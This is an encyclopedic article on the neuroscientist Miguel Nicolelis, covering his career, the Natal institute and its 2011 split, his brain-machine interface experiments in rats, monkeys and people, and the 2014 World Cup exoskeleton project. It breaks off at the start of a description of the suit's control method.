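# Miguel Nicolelis: career, brain-machine interface research and the Walk Again Project

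## Career: São Paulo, Philadelphia, Duke and Natal

Miguel Nicolelis (born in São Paulo in 1961) is a Brazilian physician and neuroscientist. He spent most of his career at Duke University in North Carolina, where his laboratory studied how large groups of brain cells work together and built devices that let animals move machines with their recorded brain activity. In Brazil, he co-founded a neuroscience institute near Natal and led the project that developed the exoskeleton shown at the opening of the 2014 World Cup.

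Neurons, or nerve cells, signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An implanted electrode is a thin conductor, often a fine metal wire, that a surgeon places in the brain to pick up the spikes of the neurons around its tip. A neuronal ensemble is a group of neurons that researchers record at the same time and analyse together. A brain-machine interface (BMI), which many researchers call a brain-computer interface, records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device, such as a robotic arm. Nicolelis came to BMIs from basic science. He wanted to know how much a researcher can learn from one neuron and how much shows up only in an ensemble.

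### Medicine, a computing thesis and 40 rejections

Nicolelis entered the University of São Paulo's medical school in 1979. Ramalho and Aranha's *Entrevista* (2008), an interview by two students at the same school, reports that he was busy with student politics and sport in those years and began research in the pathology department in his fourth year. In *Miguel Nicolelis* (2005), a long interview in Pesquisa FAPESP, the magazine of São Paulo's state research funder, he said he liked medicine but found the clinical routine duller than he had expected. In 1982, as the first personal computers were reaching Brazil, he asked that funder for a scholarship to work with computing. He was first interested in epidemiology and mathematical models of bacteria. He was also curious about the brain as a kind of large computer, and this interest grew as he studied computing.

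His mentor was César Timo-Iaria, a neurophysiologist at the university. After graduating in 1984, Nicolelis was one of only two people in his class to skip the residency exam, and he went straight into a doctorate. He later called his thesis strange, and half of it was a computing project that analysed neural connections. Experiments were hard to do in Brazil at the time, so he had long hours to read. He concluded from his reading that neuroscience had reached an impasse because researchers looked at one neuron at a time when they needed to look at many at once.

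Nicolelis's Duke University faculty profile dates his medical degree to 1984 and his PhD to 1988, while other biographies date the PhD to 1989. The earlier date has better support because Nicolelis told *Pesquisa FAPESP* that he finished his thesis in 1988. A delay between finishing the thesis and receiving the degree might explain the later date, but this is a guess.

Nicolelis told Ramalho and Aranha that, before he left São Paulo, the head of the pathology department no longer wanted him there. He said his laboratory gradually lost its telephone and other basics after he and the department head disagreed. The interview does not include the department head's account. Nicolelis has often cited the episode as an example of what he thinks is wrong with Brazilian universities, where in his view a senior professor could end a younger colleague's work at will.

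Nicolelis received about 40 rejection letters, by his own count, while looking for a place abroad. He then saw advertisements in the journal *Science* from Gordon Shepherd at Yale and John Chapin at Hahnemann University, a small institution in Philadelphia. Both accepted him. Yale wanted him to do more traditional work, while Chapin had independently reached the same conclusion as he had about recording many neurons together, and Nicolelis chose Hahnemann. He arrived on a postdoctoral scholarship from the São Paulo funder, and Chapin gave him free use of a laboratory that was already among the leaders in the field. "He put a Ferrari in my hands," Nicolelis told Pesquisa FAPESP. The university hired him only later.

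Nicolelis has one PhD, from the University of São Paulo, although some biographies list a second from this period, in physiology and biophysics at Hahnemann. Duke lists no such degree, and the Collège de France's *Short Biography* gives the University of São Paulo for both his MD and his PhD. The Santos Dumont Institute, the Brazilian research organisation he founded, lists a post-doctorate at Hahnemann in the same subjects, so somebody most likely mistook a research post for a degree.

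### Recording many neurons at once

At Hahnemann, Nicolelis worked on what became his main method, chronic multi-electrode recording, in which fine wires implanted in the brain record many single neurons at once for weeks to years. Each wire picks up spikes from a few nearby neurons, and software sorts the spikes by shape, which differs between neurons. He began with rats. Their heads are small and the connectors of the time were large, so he had to devise surgical techniques for fitting several connectors and reaching several brain areas in the same animal.

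In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos had already shown how the direction of an arm movement could emerge from the combined activity of many cells in a monkey's brain, but he recorded the cells one after another over many days and pooled the results. Pooled data can show what each neuron tends to do, but not what the neurons do in relation to one another at a given moment, and they cannot be used to drive a machine in real time. Simultaneous recording removed both limits, and because the wires stayed in place, researchers could also follow the same animal as it learned.

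Duke University credits Nicolelis with having "pioneered and perfected" the method. "Pioneered" is fair if he shares the credit, because Chapin's laboratory was already working in this direction when he arrived, and Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published recordings of large ensembles of neurons in rats in 1993.

Dale Purves, who headed a new neurobiology department at Duke, met Nicolelis on a visit to Hahnemann and spent three hours looking at his experiments. A month later, Purves invited him to give a talk. Nicolelis did not know the talk was a job interview, but he had an offer by the end of the day. Duke University lists him as assistant professor from 1994, associate professor from 1998 and full professor from 2001. The 1994 start fits his recollection that he gave the talk before Brazil won the World Cup that July. He compared setting up the laboratory to opening a bakery, since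 he had to find the students, equipment, animals and money himself. He and his first student, Asif Ghazanfar, an American of Pakistani parentage, joked that theirs was a laboratory from nowhere. Ghazanfar later became a professor at Princeton.

Nicolelis made his name the next year with *Sensorimotor encoding by synchronous neural ensemble activity at multiple levels* (1995), published in *Science* with Chapin among the co-authors. His team studied the pathway that carries touch signals from a rat's whiskers through the brainstem and the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Textbooks treated this pathway as a chain in which each station did its own job and passed the result upwards. The team recorded up to 48 single neurons simultaneously at several of these stations in awake rats.

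While the rats stood still and attentive, neurons in all three structures began to fire in a shared rhythm of 7 to 12 cycles per second, and soon afterwards the animals started to twitch their whiskers. The rhythm started in the cortex and spread to the thalamus and then the brainstem, the opposite of the direction expected in a simple relay. When something touched the whiskers, many neurons at each station responded. Nicolelis concluded, in comments to Pesquisa FAPESP, that every component of the circuit contains information from the others, and that structures share functions instead of each performing its own. The recordings show widely shared activity, but they are weaker evidence that the brain uses the shared information at every level, and 48 cells are a very small sample of the pathway.

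Nicolelis and colleagues explained the reasoning more carefully in a 1998 paper. In some parts of the cortex, a single neuron responds to touch over a large patch of skin, so its firing is a poor guide to where the touch was. The joint activity of many such neurons may still encode the location. Suppose one neuron responds to touch anywhere on the left half of the face and another to touch anywhere on the upper half. If both fire, the touch was probably in the upper left. They also raised the possibility that the timing of spikes across the group carries some of the information.

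Nicolelis recalled that by 1997 he saw little point in continuing to study touch. If this was a general principle of the brain, it had to hold for movement too, and he built a BMI to demonstrate that in a way people could see. The machine receives only the activity of the recorded neurons, so if a robotic arm reproduces the animal's movement, those neurons must have contained enough information to specify it. He worked with Chapin again on the first attempt, in which rats moved a simple lever device with their brain activity, and then turned to monkeys at Duke. He said he had no idea at the outset that the work might lead to a therapy. Later descriptions of his career, including Duke's, give the medical promise much more prominence.

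*Connection without frontiers*, a 2007 Pesquisa FAPESP report from Durham and Natal, presents his mature view that the brain's working unit is a population of neurons whose membership changes from moment to moment, and that a few hundred cells can be enough to produce a complex movement. He added that this does not abolish specialisation. The memory researcher Iván Izquierdo called the idea very sensible. Luiz Eugênio Mello, a neurophysiologist at the Federal University of São Paulo, also found it plausible but said that if the population keeps changing, it is hard to prove conclusively that it is the unit. That objection still seems right to methodologically minded readers, since a working brain-machine interface shows that an ensemble holds the information but leaves open whether other ensembles, or a stable core of specialised cells, would work as well.

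### A neuroscience institute in Natal

In 2002 Nicolelis began planning a research institute in Brazil with two other Brazilians working in the United States: Sidarta Ribeiro, a sleep and memory researcher in his laboratory, and Cláudio Mello of the Oregon Health and Science University. They modelled it on Germany's Max Planck Institutes, a network of research centres separate from the universities. They chose Natal, in the poor northeast, far from the big universities of São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro. Nicolelis argued that if the institute worked there, it could work anywhere in Brazil.

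Accounts differ on who had the idea. The Santos Dumont Institute's *History* names Nicolelis alone as creator. Ribeiro told Pesquisa FAPESP that he had carried the idea with him since his student days in Brasília, where a professor used to talk about the research ambitions of an old psychiatric hospital near São Paulo. He said he shared it with Mello, and with Nicolelis after meeting him in 1998. According to Ribeiro, Nicolelis first lent his prestige and then, around the end of 2002, added a social mission. Ribeiro also said that nothing would have come of the idea without Nicolelis's drive. The two accounts are compatible if Nicolelis counts as the builder and one of three founders.

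Pesquisa FAPESP's *Uma idéia audaciosa* (2003) reported that the group needed US$20 million and had US$50,000, all of it already set aside for a conference. The plan included a free school for 300 to 500 children. Nicolelis expected the buildings to be finished in three years and everything to be running in five at most. Two years later he told the same magazine that the project might take 20 years and that he had never promised it in two, three or four.

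In 2004 the founders' circle set up a non-profit body, the Alberto Santos Dumont Association for Research Support (AASDAP), to raise and manage the money. By October 2005 Nicolelis put the total at about US$10 million. It is worth going through the items he gave Pesquisa FAPESP:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Brazilian federal government, partly still to arrive | R$4.5 to 5.5 million |
| Sírio-Libanês Hospital, São Paulo, for the social projects | US$1 million |
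| Research contracts raised in the United States, over two or three years | US$2 million |
| Art auction in São Paulo | R$350,000 |
| Swiss partners, as help with fundraising | US$6 million |

A dollar bought a little over two reais at the time, so the first four lines come to between five and six million dollars. The rest of his total has to come from the Swiss line, which was an offer to *help raise* money in return for a sister institute in Lausanne. The money described as "raised" in 2005 was therefore closer to money raised or promised. Lily Safra, the widow of the banker Edmond Safra, gave a larger sum at the end of 2006. Nicolelis called it the biggest private donation ever made to a research venture in Brazil, but outsiders can't check this because the amount has stayed confidential.

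The institute opened in 2006 in a rented building near a shantytown in Natal, while construction went ahead in Macaíba, a town of about 60,000 people some 20 kilometres away. Ribeiro ran it as scientific coordinator, and it had 12 researchers by early 2007. That year it took the Safra name, and AASDAP opened two science centres for children from public schools, one in Natal and one in Macaíba. A health centre for women and children followed in 2008.

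The children's classes are the part of the social mission with the clearest results. When ComCiência's *Cidade do cérebro aglutina conhecimento e cidadania fora do eixo Rio-São Paulo* (2011) described a visit, the Natal centre was taking about 600 pupils a week and the Macaíba centre more than 400. Pupils got their places by lottery and came twice a week, outside school hours, for workshops in subjects such as robotics, chemistry and history. More than 3,000 had attended by then. The reporter saw a cheerful place, but the article gives no figures on what the children learned or did afterwards. Nicolelis had told Ramalho and Aranha in 2008 that the classes would become a full-time public school for 5,000 children within a year and a half, but the institute's published history mentions no such school.

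He also reported resistance from senior Brazilian scientists. In 2005 he called their outlook "very feudal" and said that they feared for their territory. In 2008 he said that they had thought the project mad but also worried that it would drain their research funds, which he found inconsistent. Luiz Eugênio Mello, who admired Nicolelis as a scientist, told Pesquisa FAPESP that the group had annoyed people at the institute's first symposium by presenting itself as the founder of neuroscience in Brazil, as though 30 or 40 years of other people's work counted for nothing. Mello also objected that Ribeiro's appointment did not seem to have come from an open selection. He acknowledged that money was part of the dispute, because funds were finite and Nicolelis's group had good political connections.

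### The split of 2011

Ribeiro and others walked out of the institute in 2011. Akst wrote in *Turmoil at Brazilian Research Center* that ten laboratory heads had shut their labs since the end of July and that more than 100 students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians had stopped working there. They complained that management was blocking their access to equipment and rooms. Nicolelis replied that the walkout was unfortunate but was their decision.

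The fullest account is by Manir (2011), in *Polêmica entre Nicolelis e cientistas volta à tona no Estadão*, a newspaper feature that quotes both sides at length. Underneath the quarrel lay an awkward arrangement. The professors were employees of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, a public body, and worked inside a private institute that Nicolelis controlled through AASDAP. As more of them arrived with students, the bills for power, water and security rose, and Nicolelis held that nobody was covering the cost. From August 2010 the university agreed to pay R$45,000 a month. The contract also limited entry to a list of 95 named people, so that adding one meant removing another. (Akst's figure of more than 110 departures is hard to square with that cap, unless some of those who left had worked elsewhere.)

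Ribeiro said that guards had turned away a foreign guest, who had come to hear a colleague's lecture, because of the list, and that he had ended up supervising a student in a snack bar. He said that towards the end there was no money for gloves and alcohol while equipment sat in unopened boxes. He described Nicolelis's leadership as autocratic and said that it inspired fear. Nicolelis answered that an institute with costly equipment and intellectual property has to know who enters the building. He said that he had kept the professors' work going with money he could have spent on anything, and that they had behaved as if they were at Harvard. He also dismissed their scientific standing, saying that none of them had an h-index, a citation measure, above 15 and that his own was around 50. The Scopus database listed his as 40, meaning that 40 of his papers had at least 40 citations each.

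They also disagreed about the funding. Nicolelis said it was 70 per cent private and 30 per cent public but gave no sums, while the professors counted almost R$57 million from the government alone. The two claims cannot be checked against each other without the private total.

The ten moved to the university's new Brain Institute, at first in a rented house that had been an acupuncture clinic. The *Presentation* page of the federal university (UFRN) dates the official opening to 13 May 2011, more than two months before the walkout, so the departure was not sudden. Ribeiro became the Brain Institute's director. Nicolelis announced 31 new professionals for his own institute, 28 of them foreigners, although its website then listed only two researchers with doctorates.

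In a follow-up report in December 2012, the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* (*Estadão*) described a "scientific blackout" at the institute since the split. The institute responded with a list of its output. According to Estadão's *Trabalhos antigos e de outros grupos são apresentados como novidades por Nicolelis* (2012), the list passed off old papers and other groups' papers as new. Nicolelis did not answer the newspaper's questions about the list, and had responded to its earlier report only on Twitter.

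### The Santos Dumont Institute and the years after Duke

The institute survived under a new legal form. In February 2014, a presidential decree recognised the Santos Dumont Institute as a Social Organisation, which lets the Brazilian government pay a private non-profit body to provide public services. That August, it took over the research centre, the health centre and the children's science centres from AASDAP, with funding under a contract with the education ministry. Nicolelis remained in charge, and Instituto Santos Dumont's *Relatório Plurianual 2014-2017* (2017) lists him as president of its board.

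The institute's research and health care have lasted better than its science classes for children. In 2013 it started what it describes as Brazil's first graduate programme in neuroengineering, and its health centre became a rehabilitation centre within the public health system. The research centre moved into its new headquarters in Macaíba in about 2018, some six years after the opening date Nicolelis was giving in 2011. The timeline in Instituto Santos Dumont's *Revista ISD* (2019) also records that the children's science centres had suspended activities.

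At Duke, Nicolelis directed the Center for Neuroengineering from 2001 to 2019 and became professor emeritus in 2021. He is also an emeritus researcher at the Santos Dumont Institute. In July 2023 he announced the Nicolelis Institute for Advanced Brain Studies, with planned sites in Brazil, the United States, Europe and Asia (Revista Fórum, *IA*, 2025). He has continued to publish, including work on rehabilitation after paralysis and a 2021 study of how large cities and highways spread COVID-19 through Brazil.

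One line of this later work goes back to 2009, when Romulo Fuentes, Nicolelis and colleagues reported in *Science* that electrical stimulation of the spinal cord restored walking in mice and rats with a model of Parkinson's disease. The disease kills cells that supply the brain with dopamine, which makes patients slow and stiff. The stimulation targets the dorsal columns, bundles of fibres that carry touch and position signals up the back of the spinal cord. In the rodents, it disrupted an abnormal slow rhythm in large groups of neurons, the kind of effect a researcher might look for after two decades of recording such groups. Spinal stimulation also avoids the brain surgery required by the established treatment with implanted electrodes.

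*Spinal cord stimulation restores locomotion in a Parkinson's disease patient and rodents*, published in *Brain Stimulation* in 2025, extends the approach to a human patient. Duke University lists the paper among Nicolelis's recent publications. Its starting point is that nobody has yet determined which stimulation settings work best. "Restores" is a strong word for a result in one patient, because Parkinson's symptoms fluctuate from day to day and respond strongly to placebo. The result is a reason to run a controlled trial.

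## Brain-machine interface experiments in rats and monkeys

Nicolelis's first BMI, built with Chapin, used a rat's brain activity instead of a lever to control a simple robot arm. In *Real-time control of a robot arm using simultaneously recorded neurons* (1999), Chapin, Moxon and colleagues first trained six rats to press a spring-loaded lever. Pressing the lever moved the arm a proportional distance through a slot in a barrier, to a dropper that released a drop of water onto it. When the rat let go, the arm returned and brought the water to the rat's mouth.

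The team then implanted electrodes in the motor cortex, which helps control movement, and in a connected part of the thalamus. They recorded 21 to 46 neurons at once in each rat. Most of these neurons fired in a burst just before a press, and a bigger burst went with a bigger press. An electronic circuit weighted the spikes on each of 32 channels and summed them into a single voltage. At the start of a session the lever moved the arm as before. After about five minutes the experimenters switched control to the voltage, so pressing the lever no longer moved the arm by itself.

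In two rats, every full press came with a burst strong enough to deliver the water. The rates in two others were 91 and 76 per cent, and all four kept working this way. The last two rats reached only 67 and 54 per cent and gave up within a minute or two. One of the best rats got water on all 15 full presses but missed it on 8 of 11 incomplete ones. This suggests that the voltage varied with the size of the intended movement, not just with whether the rat was active.

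The two animals that failed had the fewest neurons with task-related activity, 16 and 19. The team concluded that an animal needed about 20 to 25.

### What a decoder does

A decoder is the mathematical rule that turns recorded brain activity into a predicted movement or a command. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. Here is a small example with three neurons and invented numbers, in which the decoder has to work out how far an arm has reached:

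| Neuron | Weight (cm per spike) | Spikes in one tenth of a second | Spikes in the next tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | −0.2 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose the decoder also adds a constant of 1 cm. The first estimate is 1 + 3.0 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 4.2 cm, and the next is 1 + 4.0 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 6.1 cm, so the robot arm moves outwards by 1.9 cm. Neuron C has a negative weight because it fires less as the arm extends.

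Neurons are noisy, however. If neuron A fires two extra spikes by chance, the estimate is wrong by a centimetre. With 30 neurons, each weight can be smaller, and many of the random errors cancel out. In the four successful rats, the combined signal rose on average 9.2 standard deviations above its mean before a press, about 2.6 times the typical single neuron's rise of 3.6. If the neurons' noise had been completely independent and their bursts perfectly aligned, combining 32 of them would have given an improvement of about 5.7 times (the square root of 32), so the real neurons probably shared some of their noise or peaked at slightly different moments.

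The rats also learned. The set-up was a closed loop, so they could see or feel what the device did and adjust their brain activity in response. By the second day the four successful rats were getting water on 60 to 100 per cent of trials, although the correlation between the burst and the lever movement had fallen from 0.65 to 0.15. One rat earned 11 rewards in a session without moving the lever at all. Most of the time, though, the animals still reached for it. The team thought the rats might have formed the intention to press and then abandoned it, which falls short of controlling a machine with the body at rest.

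### Monkeys that reach and grasp

Johan Wessberg, Nicolelis and colleagues applied the method to owl monkeys in a paper published in *Nature* in 2000. Linear decoders predicted the path of a monkey's hand from the activity of neurons in several cortical areas, and the predictions drove a robot arm in up to three dimensions. Carmena, Lebedev and colleagues (2003), in *Learning to Control a Brain–Machine Interface for Reaching and Grasping by Primates*, describe the owl-monkey work as open loop, meaning that the robot copied the hand but the monkey got no feedback from it to learn from. The decoder's predictions also drifted over time.

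The 2003 experiment closed the loop. The team implanted 96 fine wires in one rhesus macaque and 320 in another, spread over several frontal and parietal areas of the cortex. Each monkey sat in front of a screen and held a pole. There were three tasks, all rewarded with juice:

- In the reaching task, the monkey moved the pole to bring a cursor onto a target that appeared at a random place, and had to keep it there for 150 milliseconds.
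- In the gripping task, the pole stayed still and the cursor grew as the monkey squeezed. The monkey had to match the size of a ring.
- The combined task required the monkey to reach the target and then squeeze with the right force.

For the first 30 minutes of a session, the monkeys worked with the pole while the computer fitted its decoders to their movements. The experimenters then fixed the weights and let the decoders' output move the cursor, a mode they called "brain control". The monkeys kept moving their arms at first but later stopped for periods, and the experimenters took the pole away.

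The decoder was an extended version of the weighted sum above:

y(t) = b + a(1)x(t−1) + a(2)x(t−2) + … + a(10)x(t−10) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the quantity the decoder predicts at time t, such as hand position, velocity or grip force. Each x is a list of the firing rates of all the neurons in one earlier tenth of a second, and each a is the matching list of weights. The constant is b, and ε(t) is the remaining error. The decoder uses 10 time steps, covering the last full second of activity, so with 100 neurons it has 1,000 weights for each quantity. The computer chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The team also tried more elaborate decoders, including a neural network, on the recorded data, but none was consistently better.

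In well-trained animals, the decoders accounted for up to 85 per cent of the variance in hand position, 80 per cent for velocity and 95 per cent for grip force, where 100 per cent would be a perfect prediction. These were the best results, from periods when the monkey was using the pole. At the end of a run of 42 sessions, the correlations for hand position averaged 0.75 and 0.72 in the two directions of the screen, which is a little over half of the variance. The monkeys still did about as well under brain control as with the pole, because they could see the cursor going astray and correct it.

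#### Adding the robot

Once the monkeys had learned the reaching task with the cursor alone, the team added a robot arm with a gripper. The decoder commanded the robot, and the cursor showed the position of the robot's hand. The robot responded 60 to 90 milliseconds after the decoder's output. The monkeys' performance dropped immediately, under both pole and brain control, and took about seven training sessions to return to its earlier level. In the tasks with gripping, the gripper squeezed a piece of foam while the monkey looked at a circle on the screen. The robot did reach and grasp, but no monkey in this study used it to pick up an object.

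To check whether the monkeys were really doing this without moving, the team recorded the electrical activity of three arm muscles. Under brain control without arm movements, activity varied about 15 times less than with the pole in the wrist flexors and about 10 times less in the wrist extensors, but only 2.8 times less in the biceps. Carmena and colleagues describe muscle activity as absent, which is more accurate for the wrist muscles than for the biceps. Even so, the monkeys were clearly not driving the robot by making the usual movement out of sight.

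#### Where the information was

The experiment also tested Nicolelis's older idea that the brain spreads its work over many areas. The team ran the decoders on the neurons of one area at a time and measured how much of the variance each could explain:

| Cortical area | Neurons | Hand position | Velocity | Grip force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary motor | 33–56 | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Supplementary motor | 16–19 | 51% | 51% | 19% |
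| Dorsal premotor | 64 | 48% | 46% | 29% |
| Primary somatosensory (touch) | 21–39 | 48% | 35% | 15% |
| Posterior parietal | 63–64 | 25% | 52% | 73% |

Every area held some information about every quantity, as Nicolelis expected. But the primary motor cortex held the most information about each one, even though its sample had fewer neurons than the premotor or parietal samples, so the results support specialisation between areas as well as shared information.

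Researchers disagreed at the time about how many neurons an interface needs. Two other groups had got monkeys to control cursors with between 8 and 30 recorded units, while Nicolelis argued for hundreds or thousands. In the 2003 data, a decoder typically needed more than 30 randomly chosen neurons for an acceptable prediction. The stronger argument for large samples was that electrodes fail and cells die, and an interface that depends on a dozen neurons has few to spare.

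Many motor neurons fire more for movements in one direction than in others. When the monkeys switched to brain control without arm movements, this preference weakened in 68 per cent of the cells and strengthened in 18 per cent. With practice, groups of neurons came to prefer similar directions. The team proposed that the brain was incorporating the robot's behaviour into its maps of movement, and predicted that patients would come to feel such a device as part of their bodies. The recordings are good evidence of learning, but they don't directly show what the monkeys felt. Some of the change probably came from losing the usual sensations of a moving arm, though the team answered that the preferences had also weakened, to a lesser degree, while the monkeys were still moving their arms.

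### Eleven patients and a robot in Kyoto

Nicolelis's first recordings in people came soon after. *Ensemble recordings of human subcortical neurons* (Patil et al., 2004) reports recordings from 11 patients who were awake during surgery for Parkinson's disease or tremor. Surgeons routinely record from deep brain structures in these operations to find the right spot for a permanent electrode. The team made these recordings with an array of 32 fine wires while the patients played a video game by squeezing with one hand. From the activity of groups of 3 to 55 neurons, the team predicted grip force over 30-second test periods, with a correlation of up to 0.82.

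The computer made these predictions afterwards, from stored data, so no patient controlled a device. Nicolelis said the team had only five minutes of data on each patient, according to Duke Health's *Human Studies Show Feasibility of Brain-Machine Interfaces*. The article also gives July 2004 as the publication date, so the 2011 date in at least one widely read biography is wrong. The group had applied for approval to implant electrodes long-term in quadriplegic patients and expected to run those tests over the next three to five years.

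The next experiments involved leg movement. In January 2008, Duke and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) announced that a monkey in North Carolina had made a humanoid robot walk in Kyoto. According to JST's *World's First Bipedal Locomotion with a Humanoid Robot* (2008), the researchers had trained two monkeys to walk upright on a treadmill and predicted the positions of their leg joints from the activity of several hundred neurons. The robot was 155 cm tall and weighed 85 kg.

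*Monkey's Thoughts Propel Robot, a Step That May Help Humans*, Blakeslee's New York Times report, describes the session with one of the monkeys, Idoya. Electrodes recorded from 250 to 300 neurons in the leg area of her brain. She watched the robot's legs on a large screen and got treats when its joints moved in step with hers. The signals went to Japan and the video came back in less than a quarter of a second. After an hour the researchers stopped the treadmill. Idoya stood still with her eyes on the screen, and the robot kept walking for three minutes.

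Nicolelis took this to mean that Idoya's motor cortex had begun to treat the robot's legs as her own. The observation comes from one session with one animal, however, and Idoya may simply have kept producing the activity that had been earning her treats. The same article's claim that the computer could predict her leg movements three to four seconds ahead also looks doubtful, because the laboratory's decoder for walking estimated leg position from the preceding half-second of neural activity.

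The robot controlled much of the walking itself. Mitsuo Kawato, who led the Japanese side, used the more careful phrase "locomotion-like movement" in *Brain controlled robots* (2008). He explained that a robot fed directly with a monkey's joint angles would fall over because its body is different, so it needed its own controller to produce a stable rhythm of steps. The main lesson he drew for future interfaces was that decoding a trajectory is enough to move a cursor or reach for a target, but walking and handling objects need some intelligence in the machine.

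Nicolelis told Blakeslee that he and a neurosurgeon in São Paulo planned to show by the end of 2008 that people could move an exoskeleton with their thoughts. They meant to use electrodes implanted in patients with a paralysed arm. His public demonstration came in 2014 and used electrodes on the scalp instead.

### Artificial touch

The monkeys in the 2003 experiments could see what the robot was doing but could not feel it. O'Doherty, Lebedev and colleagues (2011), in *Active tactile exploration using a brain-machine-brain interface*, added a signal from the machine back to the brain. Two monkeys used activity from the motor cortex to move a virtual arm over three objects that looked identical. When the arm touched one, electrodes delivered small pulses of current to the part of the cortex that handles touch. Each object had its own pattern of pulses, in effect an artificial texture, and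 both monkeys learned to find the object that brought a reward.

The main technical advance was a system that rapidly alternated between recording and stimulating, because the pulses would otherwise drown out the much weaker signals from the neurons. The review *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* recounts that Ranulfo Romo and colleagues had already shown that monkeys could compare pulses of current in the touch cortex with real vibrations on their fingertips. O'Doherty and Lebedev's monkeys used artificial touch to guide an arm they were moving with the same interface.

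Telling three patterns apart is far from feeling an object. Sliman Bensmaia, who worked on the same problem at another laboratory, told National Geographic in *Monkeys grab and feel virtual objects with thoughts alone* that a useful prosthesis would need signals the brain could interpret intuitively, or they might confuse patients instead of helping them. *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* (Hobbs, Greenspon and colleagues, 2025), which Bensmaia co-authored, has since taken up that problem in people, testing pulses modelled on the nervous system's own response to touch.

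### Linked brains

*A brain-to-brain interface for real-time sharing of sensorimotor information* (Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments in which a computer connected the brains of pairs of rats. The "encoder" rat saw a light above one of two levers and pressed that lever for a reward. The computer converted a sample of the encoder's motor cortex activity into pulses of current in the motor cortex of a "decoder" rat, which had the same two levers but no light to indicate which one to press. The encoder got an extra reward whenever the decoder chose correctly.

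*When "I" becomes "We"*, a paper on the ethics of the technology, notes that the decoders performed at chance without the link. With it they did significantly better, reaching about 70 per cent correct at best. A second version, in which the encoder judged the width of an opening with its whiskers, also worked. The team also linked a rat in Natal with one in Durham over the internet. Duke Health's *Brain-to-brain interface allows transmission of tactile and motor information between rats* presented the work as a step towards an "organic computer" made of many brains.

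Science News reported that sceptics found the experiments eye-catching but thought they added nothing to the understanding of the brain. Other critics complained of missing controls, and one compared the work to a bad Hollywood script. But Ron Frostig, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine, called it "an amazing paper" and a beautiful proof of principle. Another defender valued it for showing that interfaces can be scientific tools as well as prostheses.

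The decoder rat received information from another animal's brain in real time, which nobody had shown before, but it received very little. A perfect link would carry one bit per trial (left or right), whereas a choice that is correct 70 per cent of the time carries only about an eighth of a bit. The rat also had to learn what the pulses meant, much as it could have learned to follow a buzzer. Nothing like a thought or a sensation passed between the two animals. Years later, *Direct Communication Between Brains*, a systematic review, found that systems for sending instructions and answers between people were still limited to binary signals.

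In 2015 the laboratory published two studies of larger groups of animals, which it called "Brainets". In one, three monkeys jointly moved a virtual arm in three dimensions, each controlling only two. A computer combined their brain activity, and no signals passed from one brain to another. In the other, the team connected the brains of four rats with recording and stimulating electrodes and used the linked brains for simple computing tasks, such as classifying patterns. The group did as well as single rats or better. The monkey study makes a reasonable case for shared control, since combining several noisy signals can work better than using one. The case for using rats as computers is much weaker, because an ordinary chip does the same tasks faster and doesn't require implanting electrodes in animals.

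### Was Nicolelis first?

Nicolelis's own papers contradict Duke University's statement that he "was first to propose and demonstrate" that animals and humans can control prosthetic devices directly with their brain activity.

The proposal was at least two decades old. Carmena and colleagues, with Nicolelis as senior author, credit Edward Schmidt with suggesting in 1980 that an interface could bypass a damaged spinal cord. They trace the first experimental support to Eberhard Fetz, who showed from 1969 onwards that monkeys could learn to raise or lower the firing of single cortical neurons when given feedback about it. Fetz's monkeys moved the needle of a meter this way, which was already a very simple closed loop.

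The claim about human subjects is the weakest. By 1998 Philip Kennedy and Roy Bakay had implanted an electrode in a paralysed patient, who learned to control the signals it recorded. Kennedy later reported that patients had moved a cursor with such signals. In 1999 Niels Birbaumer's group described a spelling device controlled by scalp recordings. Duke's surgical study followed in 2004, and its patients did not use their brain signals to control anything.

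Nicolelis has a stronger claim to credit for the animal experiments, but he shares it with others. Chapin was the corresponding author of the 1999 rat paper, in which four of the six rats obtained water through the interface, and his grants funded the work. In 2002, two other groups reported monkeys controlling cursors in a closed loop, a year before Nicolelis's laboratory published its own closed-loop results.

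*Building Brain–Machine Interfaces to Restore Neurological Functions*, a chapter in a 2008 book that Nicolelis edited, makes a narrower claim.

According to that chapter, the 1999 experiment was the first in which ensembles of recorded neurons directly controlled a robotic manipulator. This version of the claim is accurate, because earlier researchers had used single neurons or reconstructed movements from stored recordings, while Chapin and Nicolelis converted the activity of dozens of neurons into commands in real time.

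The 2003 study added a real robot arm to the closed loop of the 2002 cursor experiments, and the same group of neurons controlled both reaching and grasping. The 2011 interface combined brain control with artificial touch.

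## The Walk Again Project and the 2014 World Cup demonstration

After the monkey experiments, Nicolelis led the Walk Again Project, an international non-profit consortium that set out to have a paraplegic Brazilian open the 2014 World Cup with a kick. The kicker would wear a brain-controlled exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the wearer's limbs. According to Duke Today's *Mind Over Matter* (2014), Nicolelis took the idea to Brazil's president before he had a prototype. The government approved the funding in January 2013, which left 17 months to build the exoskeleton and train the patients.

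Duke Today puts the grant at about US$14 million, including money for related programmes. Finep, the federal agency that finances innovation, lists a non-repayable R$33 million for the project. The two figures are roughly equal at the exchange rates of the time.

The consortium had 156 scientists, according to *Paraplegic in 'Iron Man' bodysuit to open World Cup* (Sulleiro, 2014). *A High Tech Kickoff for the World Cup*, from the Swiss university EPFL, lists EPFL, Duke, the Technical University of Munich (TUM), the Natal institute and a company near Paris among the partners. EPFL developed the sensory feedback, and Gordon Cheng's group at TUM supplied an artificial skin that sensed touch. Six men and two women, all paralysed below the waist, trained at a new laboratory in São Paulo.

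### How the suit worked

The suit used EEG (electroencephalography), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, without surgery. Each electrode picks up the blurred sum of activity from a huge number of neurons, so EEG gives much less detail about an intended movement than wires inside the brain do. The designers therefore used EEG to choose between a few commands, such as "walk", "stop" and "kick", and the robot computed its own joint movements, an approach engineers call shared control.

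Shokur, Donati and colleagues (2018), in *Training with brain-machine interfaces, visuo-tactile feedback and assisted locomotion*, describe the first control method, which worked as follows:

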